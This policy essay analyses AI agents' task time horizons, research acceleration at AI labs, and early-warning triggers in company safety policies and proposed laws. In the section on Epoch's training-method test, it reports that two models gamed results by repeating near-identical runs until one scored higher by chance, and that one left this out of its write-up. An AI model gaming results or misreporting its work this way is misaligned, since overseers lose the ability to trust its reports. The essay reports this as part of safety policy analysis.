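OpenAI tracks how coding agents perform on its researchers' own work. A language model reads the researchers' sessions with the agents, judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task, which are in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's logistic curve to those rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a doubling scale.

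| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but it is an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than two hours, and a small change in the data shifts it a lot. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would still be about 2.3 hours.

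The pace is uncertain too, because researchers delegated different tasks in October than in March. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The September report also found that they were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. If requests of the same length also became harder, the measured improvement would understate the models' progress.

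A single horizon for "AI research" also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. On October's curve, success would fall that far if task length doubled 5.3 times. Some of the difference may be due to length, if the coding tasks were longer.

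Automating AI research depends partly on the work that agents still rarely do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, grouped into six phases. Agents were doing more in every phase by August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Between February and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

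### The gap between benchmarks and workplaces

A benchmark horizon of 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours, a gap of 4.2 doublings. Naam's ratios at 80% success, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. Naam concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

The larger number in each ratio is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam took models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converted them into METR horizons. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that steady growth in an index of this kind corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, so a modest error in the score can become a large one in hours.

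In this case the converted figure is plausible. Naam also gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading edge of the field on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply workplace horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, close to the 16 minutes calculated above from OpenAI's October rates. Multiplying 12 to 16 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of about 7 to 9 hours. 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long, so the 50% horizon would be roughly 26 to 54 hours, which fits the reported working week.

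The ratios of 133 and 177 are weaker. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success would mean 107 to 160 hours at 50%, well beyond a working week. These ratios also compare the field's best estimated performance with the results of one company's agents. If the best model belonged to Anthropic, part of the ratio would measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google, a possibility Naam discusses in reply to critics. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they match the benchmark estimate to the models the companies were using.

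Even the matched ratios depend heavily on the choice of 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of eight in OpenAI's October data, compared with four to six on METR's tasks. One reason may be that researchers sometimes assign impossible tasks, such as fixing a fault that doesn't exist or using data the agent can't access. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, success rates on the rest would be 57% and 44%, the 50% horizon would be about 4 hours, and the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. That alone would cut a ratio of 33 to about 12. Naam also answers this objection, but nobody outside the companies can count the impossible tasks.

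The two scales may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the material, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as those who know it. OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take. If its classifier's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, an hour on OpenAI's scale could correspond to 5 to 18 hours on METR's, enough to account for most or all of the gap at 50% success.

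Naam's comparison therefore leaves open how capable the models are, but it shows how a statute could set the wrong threshold. Suppose experts tell a legislature that research will be automated once AI can do a month of a laboratory's own work unaided, and the legislature writes that into law as 167 hours on METR's scale. If the workplace scale is 33 times stricter, the experts' month corresponds to about 5,500 hours on METR's scale.

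### Acceleration before full automation

The main objection to treating workplace horizons as reassuring is that AI can speed up research long before it can do long tasks alone. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that AI systems now write the code and increasingly the tests that check it, which automates a major component of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it.

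METR (2026) had raised the same point in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, faulting the company's argument for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, looking for such acceleration inside Anthropic. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They had no access to the unreleased models.

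The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

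METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a smaller lasting speed-up, to 1.6 times the earlier growth rate, also fitted quite well if it followed a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models.

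The redactions remove the evidence that would help most in locating the hazardous horizon. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, but couldn't describe them publicly. A bottleneck that more AI labour can't relieve would put the danger further away, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has found one. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

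Still, evidence from inside the company offers some corroboration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private risk report put its central estimate of the research speedup from AI just below a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In the public version, Anthropic had said only that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two.

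This happened while models could do only part of the work. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and given no other help, Anthropic would have worked about 1.35 times as fast. If 80% of METR's 0.9-fold increase was due to AI, the corresponding figure is about 1.7 times. If both figures are roughly right, help with work that people still led must account for much of the difference.

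AI could speed up the whole research process by helping with only part of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is very loose evidence, but if it were true for 46% of the research process and AI did nothing for the rest, the whole process would run about 1.7 times as fast. None of the accelerated tasks would have to take a person as long as a week.

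The same arithmetic would limit overall speed to less than twice the original, however fast the 46% became, because people would still be doing the other 54% at the old pace. OpenAI makes this argument about its own laboratory and expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Acceleration can therefore start at a fairly short horizon and then stall, unless AI takes over the remaining work.

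### A test of inventing a training method

Much of the remaining work consists of having ideas, testing them and recognising which ones are good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of how well AI does this work, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

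Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains the task didn't allow. Sol's method also seemed to copy existing ones. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and the transcripts show that they understood what they were doing. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory using such models for research would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time that automation saves.

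The models also had difficulty implementing ideas. While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement the technique after several failed experiments.

This case study covers one task and a handful of models, which is too little to estimate a success rate or a time horizon. But two other case studies had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* studied agents working on two unpublished research questions. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. OpenAI's staff also complained about agents' research judgement. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to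 people, although they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Two hazards on one scale

A law against "automated AI research" could target AI that makes research much faster while people still direct it, or AI that can carry on the research without them. METR's assessment suggests that the first may already exist, with leading models at a horizon of about 40 hours. Epoch's test suggests that the second doesn't exist yet.

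In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration. A legislature worried about the speed of research would therefore put the hazardous horizon at 40 hours or less, while one worried about AI doing research without people would put it above 40 hours. The forecasts are consistent with anything from 80 hours to several thousand for the latter.

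Together with uncertainty about how benchmark hours convert to workplace hours, this makes an error of several doublings quite possible. The table shows how such an error affects the buffer in the running example, where the law sets the trigger at 84 hours, one doubling below the assumed hazardous horizon of 167 hours. The example also assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months, the safeguard takes six months and there is no detection lag.

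| True hazardous horizon | Error in the law's figure | From trigger to hazard | Safeguard ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 hours | 5 doublings too high | hazard came 14.4 months earlier | 20.4 months late |
| 42 hours | 2 doublings too high | hazard came 3.6 months earlier | 9.6 months late |
| 167 hours | none | 3.6 months | 2.4 months late |
| 670 hours | 2 doublings too low | 10.8 months | 4.8 months early |
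| 5,300 hours | 5 doublings too low | 21.6 months | 15.6 months early |

A five-doubling error in the estimated hazardous horizon is much larger than a one-doubling buffer. If the true horizon is lower than estimated, the obligation begins more than a year after the danger. If it is higher, developers run the safeguard for well over a year before it is needed, or for three years if horizons double only every seven months. Increasing the buffer from one doubling to two would start the obligation 3.6 months earlier.

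The hazardous horizon is no longer equally likely to be above or below the law's figure, at least for research done without people. Models with 5-hour horizons came out in 2025 and did not take over AI research, which rules out the first row. The same reasoning now rules out horizons up to about 40 hours, two doublings below the law's figure, provided that developers' unreleased models have not gone further than METR and Epoch could see. These observations do not limit how far above the law's figure the hazardous horizon could be.

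Removing everything below 40 hours from the earlier bell curve raises the middle estimate by about a third, from 167 hours to about 220, but roughly triples the horizon with a 5% chance of already being hazardous, from 17 hours to about 50. At the November pace, however, leading models would go from 40 hours to 50 in about five weeks. A legislature that accepts a 5% risk and needs six months for the safeguard would have had to set its trigger at about 16 hours, which the leading models have already passed.

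## Early triggers in company policies and regulatory proposals

A law passed today would therefore come too late to give six months' warning at a 5% risk. AI companies have set early triggers for themselves since 2023, and their record is the closest thing to a practical test of buffers. The evidence is limited because most of it concerns one company, Anthropic, and comes from its own documents. Each episode can show how one trigger worked or failed, but not how often triggers work or fail.

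### Testing early or testing the finished model

To avoid releasing a dangerous model, a developer can test each finished model just before release, or it can test an earlier, similar model against a threshold set well below the dangerous level of capability. If the earlier model falls short of that threshold, its successor is very unlikely to be dangerous, and the developer can release it without waiting for another full round of tests.

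Testing the finished model measures what people will use. The developer doesn't have to predict how much better the next model will be, and a threshold set at the dangerous level of capability causes fewer false alarms than one set far below it. But the tests come when the company is most eager to release. In 2024 OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o to avoid a delay. It then tested an unfinished version of o1, which did worse on some tests than o1-preview, an earlier model that was already public.

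This design also gives no warning time, so a developer whose finished model turns out to be dangerous must either hold it back for the whole response time or use it without protections. If the danger is automated research, staff may already be using the model when this is discovered.

A conservative threshold gives testers more time and lets work on safeguards begin before the danger exists. But the developer has to predict how far capabilities could rise between tests, and may have to prepare for dangers that are still far off. Anthropic chose this design in 2023 and quantified the prediction.

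### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models at ASL-2. ASL-3, which required much stronger protection against theft and misuse, applied to any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a specified list of tasks.

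The early triggers for autonomy and AI research have changed with each major version of the policy:

| In force from | Early trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests set to fire sixfold below the danger | Pause training until safeguards are ready |
| October 2024 | A wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks | Prepare stronger security, report progress, test for the full threshold |
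| February 2026 | None below the main research threshold | None |

Anthropic measured the sixfold distance in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to train a model if training methods had not improved. If a new model uses twice as much computation as the last one, and better methods make each unit three times as productive, its effective compute is six times as large.

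Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The buffer between the trigger and the danger level had to be larger than the fourfold testing interval. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the trigger is at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and training continues to 396 units before the next test, which sets off the trigger. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches the danger level, so training can continue while the testers finish.

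Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from extra computation and threefold from better methods. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months, or about 2.3 doublings of the time horizon if each takes 4.3 months. The remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about two months. These conversions are rough because the ninefold figure is only an illustration.

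Anthropic's policy could use a two-month buffer because it required the company to stop training if a model reached the trigger before the safeguards were ready. A pause takes effect at once, so the buffer had to cover only the time between tests. If a law lets training continue while the developer builds the safeguards, its buffer must also cover the whole response time. Two months would be far too short to build strong security, so the policy is a poor precedent for such a law.

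The policy also had a procedure for false alarms. After the trigger fired, Anthropic would examine whether the test had been too cautious, leaving a buffer of more than sixfold. If so, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Some such procedure is necessary because a first threshold is unlikely to be exactly right. But Anthropic would make this judgment itself while its expensive training run was on hold, so it would have a financial incentive to find that the alarm was false.

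In practice, the buffer led only to regular testing. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 when it revised the policy in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

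Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, and nothing that happened with its 2024 models contradicts that judgment. Still, nobody could have known whether the trigger in that domain was a factor of six below the dangerous level or only a factor of two. A law that specified a buffer in effective compute would have the same weakness unless the regulator could check at what level of effective compute the danger began.

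### A checkpoint at tasks of two to eight hours

In the October 2024 version, Anthropic (2024) dropped the sixfold figure because, according to the changelog, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a model that narrowly failed two-hour tasks in one round could be past six-hour tasks by the next, unless a fourfold increase in effective compute triggered an earlier test.

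Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough below every threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This shifted the burden of proof onto the company, but the chief executive and one other officer had the final say on whether the case was good enough, and a chief executive has strong commercial reasons to accept it. But staff had to write the case first, and the board and an independent trust received it before release.

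Anthropic changed its trigger for self-replication to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and preparation instead of automatically requiring ASL-3, because Anthropic had decided the abilities it originally listed did not warrant such strong safeguards. The company also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI development.

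The checkpoint below that threshold was the ability to carry out, without human help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic would treat the research threshold as ruled out for any model that couldn't do this. This is the closest any of these policies comes to a trigger based on the time horizon. The middle of the range on a doubling scale is four hours, which is 5.4 doublings below 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would give about 19 months of warning.

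The checkpoint had no stated success rate, so it is hard to say when models reached it. If succeeding half the time at two-hour tasks is enough, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it in September 2025. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour tasks, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, which the leading models seem to have reached only around November 2026. People reading the checkpoint in good faith could therefore disagree by more than a year about when the duties began.

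In 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into AI R&D-4, which covered the automation of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, which covered dramatic acceleration. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the checkpoint below both. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 security standard. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the full research thresholds. None of these duties would stop a model's training or release.

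### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because the model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, though it had not shown that it had.

Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. This was partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

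The early trigger led Anthropic to introduce classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and to strengthen its protection against theft. The rule about the burden of proof was essential because the laboratory trial would not have provided proof of danger.

The safeguards were also easier to adopt because Anthropic had been preparing them since 2023 and found that it could run them at a reasonable cost. Version 2.2, which took effect the same month, also narrowed the standard by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic was able to change the standard without anyone else's agreement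 just before it had to meet it.

Acting early also had a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to adopt safeguards, but its case was weak because it was unsure whether its own model was dangerous. Any precautionary trigger has this problem because it takes effect before the evidence is convincing. A company that relies on its own early trigger to persuade its rivals will therefore usually act alone.

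### What happened when models passed the checkpoint

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, well inside the checkpoint's range of two to eight hours. By then, reaching the checkpoint could change little, because ASL-3 security had been in place since May due to the biological danger and Anthropic had already tested Claude Opus 4 for the AI R&D-4 threshold.

Passing the checkpoint removed the easy way to rule out AI R&D-4. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and now depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 also on 10 February.

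AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The document did much of this, even though Anthropic maintained that its model was below the threshold. This was precautionary, and it gave outsiders something to examine. But Anthropic produced the document because of a separate promise, so it's hard to attribute this precaution to the checkpoint.

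### Version 3.0 and its critics

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a single threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5, the higher of the two old thresholds, in the same way. The new version dropped the lower threshold, which Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed, and the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low.

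Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the possibility that some safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from governments.

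Williams and Freund discuss a further reason, which applies to any trigger with burdensome consequences. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause. The company therefore had an incentive to keep finding that its models fell just short, which could mislead the public about the risk. Removing the pause requirement weakens that incentive but also removes the protection a pause would provide. The requirement could stay if an outside body decided whether a model had crossed the threshold.

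Williams and Freund have mixed views of the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments too. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. On the positive side, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports that cover some models it uses only internally. The old promise to pause had an exception if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They conclude that openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one the company wouldn't honour.

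Anthropic then changed the new research threshold twice in five months. In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Since July, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The July version also measures the doubling against the best sustained pace of AI progress before AI contributed much. The threshold would not apply if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic concedes that it has struggled to turn the idea into a workable test.

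METR's October estimate put the acceleration at Anthropic just short of a doubling, so small changes in the definition of the threshold could determine whether the company has crossed it.

Anthropic intends this threshold to mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which is the danger itself, so the buffer is zero. The buffer may be negative if Anthropic has to observe a doubled pace before declaring one, since METR needed eleven weeks to study the acceleration that had already happened. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling, which could recover some of that time. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder duties.

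The early duties that remain concern information. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they can more than triple in six months, so the 30-day rule is more useful than the regular reports. Anthropic is certain to delay development only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses the research threshold.

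### Early warnings elsewhere

Google DeepMind organises its safety framework around Critical Capability Levels. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), each level is the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need in order to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. DeepMind runs early-warning tests to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels, and then draws up a response. This design is conservative, but in late 2024 DeepMind had not yet specified how far below the levels its alerts should be, so outsiders can't work out how much time an alert would give.

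METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. It proposes "pre-hazard" thresholds, which are scores on cheap public tests set well below those of human experts and leading models. One of the tests is a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, on which human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73% and GPT-4o 57%. The template leaves the threshold blank, but a developer that followed its advice would have to choose a score below 57%.

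Crossing a pre-hazard threshold starts a more thorough and expensive round of testing, but doesn't immediately require any safeguard. The developer repeats the testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. An outside organisation reviews the results and decides with a company committee which dangerous capabilities the developer can rule out. The developer halts development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches its model's capabilities.

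The template thus separates the decision to test further from the decision to respond, which Anthropic's first policy combined. A very low trigger is acceptable when it leads only to better tests, and the more burdensome response waits for stronger evidence. The trigger for the first test must still be far enough below the dangerous level to leave time for the second round of testing, and METR lets each company set that distance.

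Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that understate what it can do, and safeguards that fail.

The code requires only that the margin be appropriate and doesn't specify its size, so a company could comply with a margin of half a doubling or five doublings. One advantage over the voluntary policies is that the code spells out obligations in the EU's AI Act, so a regulator can ask a company to justify the margin it chose.

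### Proposals that specify a distance

Proposals for new laws are often more specific than company policies, because the people who write them don't have to live with the consequences. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four ways for the American government to slow the development of the most capable AI. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another would set minimum shares of a company's computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, followed this in November with a more concrete plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

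Their third option sets an explicit buffer by allowing a company to use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, nine months is 2.5 doublings, so when the newest model reached a time horizon of 167 hours, the models used for research would be at about 30 hours. Amodei's suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days would put them only 0.5 to 0.8 doublings behind.

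A lag of this kind is more practical than a trigger in hours because the regulator only needs the date on which training ended. It doesn't have to know where the hazardous horizon is or measure any model's horizon. Auditors would still have to determine which uses of a newer model count as AI research. The lag also only postpones the danger. If a model with a 167-hour horizon is hazardous when it does research, the company would be allowed to use it for research nine months after training ended, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

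Foreign competition limits how long a lag can be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which compares rules of this kind mathematically, takes its deadline from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Under a nine-month lag, American companies would do research with nine-month-old models. A rival without the rule could use its newest models, which would match American ones four to eight months old, so it would have better AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Whether a nine-month lag is sustainable depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from such copying.

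The fourth option is a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% a year, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30% if their risks were independent. One company's 11% is about a thousand times the limit that British nuclear regulators apply. Lifland and colleagues consider this option ideal if it is run well, because it would reward companies for using safer methods. But they warn that risk assessments are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

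IFP, an American think tank, proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would specify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new AI applications. Redirecting resources costs less than halting them, so by the newsvendor rule such a threshold could be lower than one that requires a full stop.

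A trigger can also be a forecast. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or other outside body build AI forecasters with access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific dangers, such as a biological disaster or self-improving AI, one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Regulation would begin when the estimates were high enough.

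This would make calculating a buffer almost unnecessary, because there would be no need to convert months into doublings and doublings into hours. If a safeguard takes six months to build and being late is 20 times as bad as being early, the obligation should begin when the six-month forecast reaches about 5%. But all the uncertainty would move into the forecasts, and forecasts of rare events are hard to check. Cotra's forecast of the longest time horizon more than quadrupled within two months, even though horizons are much easier to predict than catastrophes. A forecast might work best alongside a fixed trigger in hours, with the obligation starting when either is reached.

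### Who can move the trigger

Anthropic weakened or removed each of its early triggers for autonomy and AI research before the trigger required it to do anything expensive. It dropped the sixfold buffer, turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint, and later removed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint and the threshold for entry-level research. It added new thresholds in the meantime, but in 2026 it kept only the highest of its AI research thresholds.

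Some of these changes look right in hindsight. Models with five-hour horizons did not automate AI research, so triggering an expensive duty at that level would have been a false alarm. A company that learns its trigger is too low should be able to raise it. But Anthropic left no checkpoint, when the natural correction would have been a higher one, perhaps at tasks lasting several days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a trigger or retreating from a commitment when that company holds the evidence, makes the decision and pays for the safeguard.

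Anthropic kept to its biological trigger, and the main difference from the trigger for automated research seems to be the cost of compliance. The company had the ASL-3 safeguards almost ready and could afford them. For automated research, it expected eventually to need protection against state attackers, which it doubts any company can achieve alone. One company's history can't establish a general rule, but this pattern is what we would expect from commercial incentives. Companies may adopt cheap early duties voluntarily, so a law is likely to make the most difference for the expensive ones.

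METR compared twelve company policies and found that nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy but lets them choose the thresholds, so a company could set every threshold at the point of danger, with no buffer, and still comply. A legislature that didn't want to set thresholds itself could still require a company to get a regulator's approval before raising or removing one that its models were approaching. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade the regulator that its threshold for entry-level research was too low before abandoning it in February 2026.

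## How long safeguards and laws take to put in place

A regulator can enforce a company's triggers only after a law allows it to. Legislators need time to pass that law, and companies then need additional time to comply. The buffer has to cover only the response time if the law is already in force when a model reaches the trigger. If legislators start writing the law only then, the buffer also has to cover the time they take to make the rules.

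Passing the law in advance allows a much higher trigger. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, a law takes a year to pass, and horizons double every 3.6 months. If the law is already in place, a trigger at 53 hours leaves just enough time to build the safeguard before horizons reach 167 hours. If the legislature starts work only when the trigger is reached, the law and safeguard together take 18 months, so the trigger must be 5.2 hours, which leading models passed in 2025.

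### Passing a law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect just under 12 months after it was introduced. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, the legislature passed the final version on 13 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The bill spent eight months in the legislature, and companies had three months after the signing to prepare.

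A stricter law would probably take longer. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and the Assembly approved it by 59 votes to 7. California needed almost 23 months, counting from February 2024, when Wiener introduced an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. New York's similar law took nine and a half months from introduction to signature, but the governor signed it only on condition that the legislature amend it.

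Changing a law's trigger also takes time. SB 53 covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that better methods could produce riskier models below that threshold. The law therefore requires a state department to report every year on whether to update the thresholds, but the first report isn't due until 2027. By then the law will have been in effect for at least a year, long enough for the time horizon to double more than three times if it doubles every 3.6 months.

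The European Union took longer to reach enforcement. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, after years of negotiation. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

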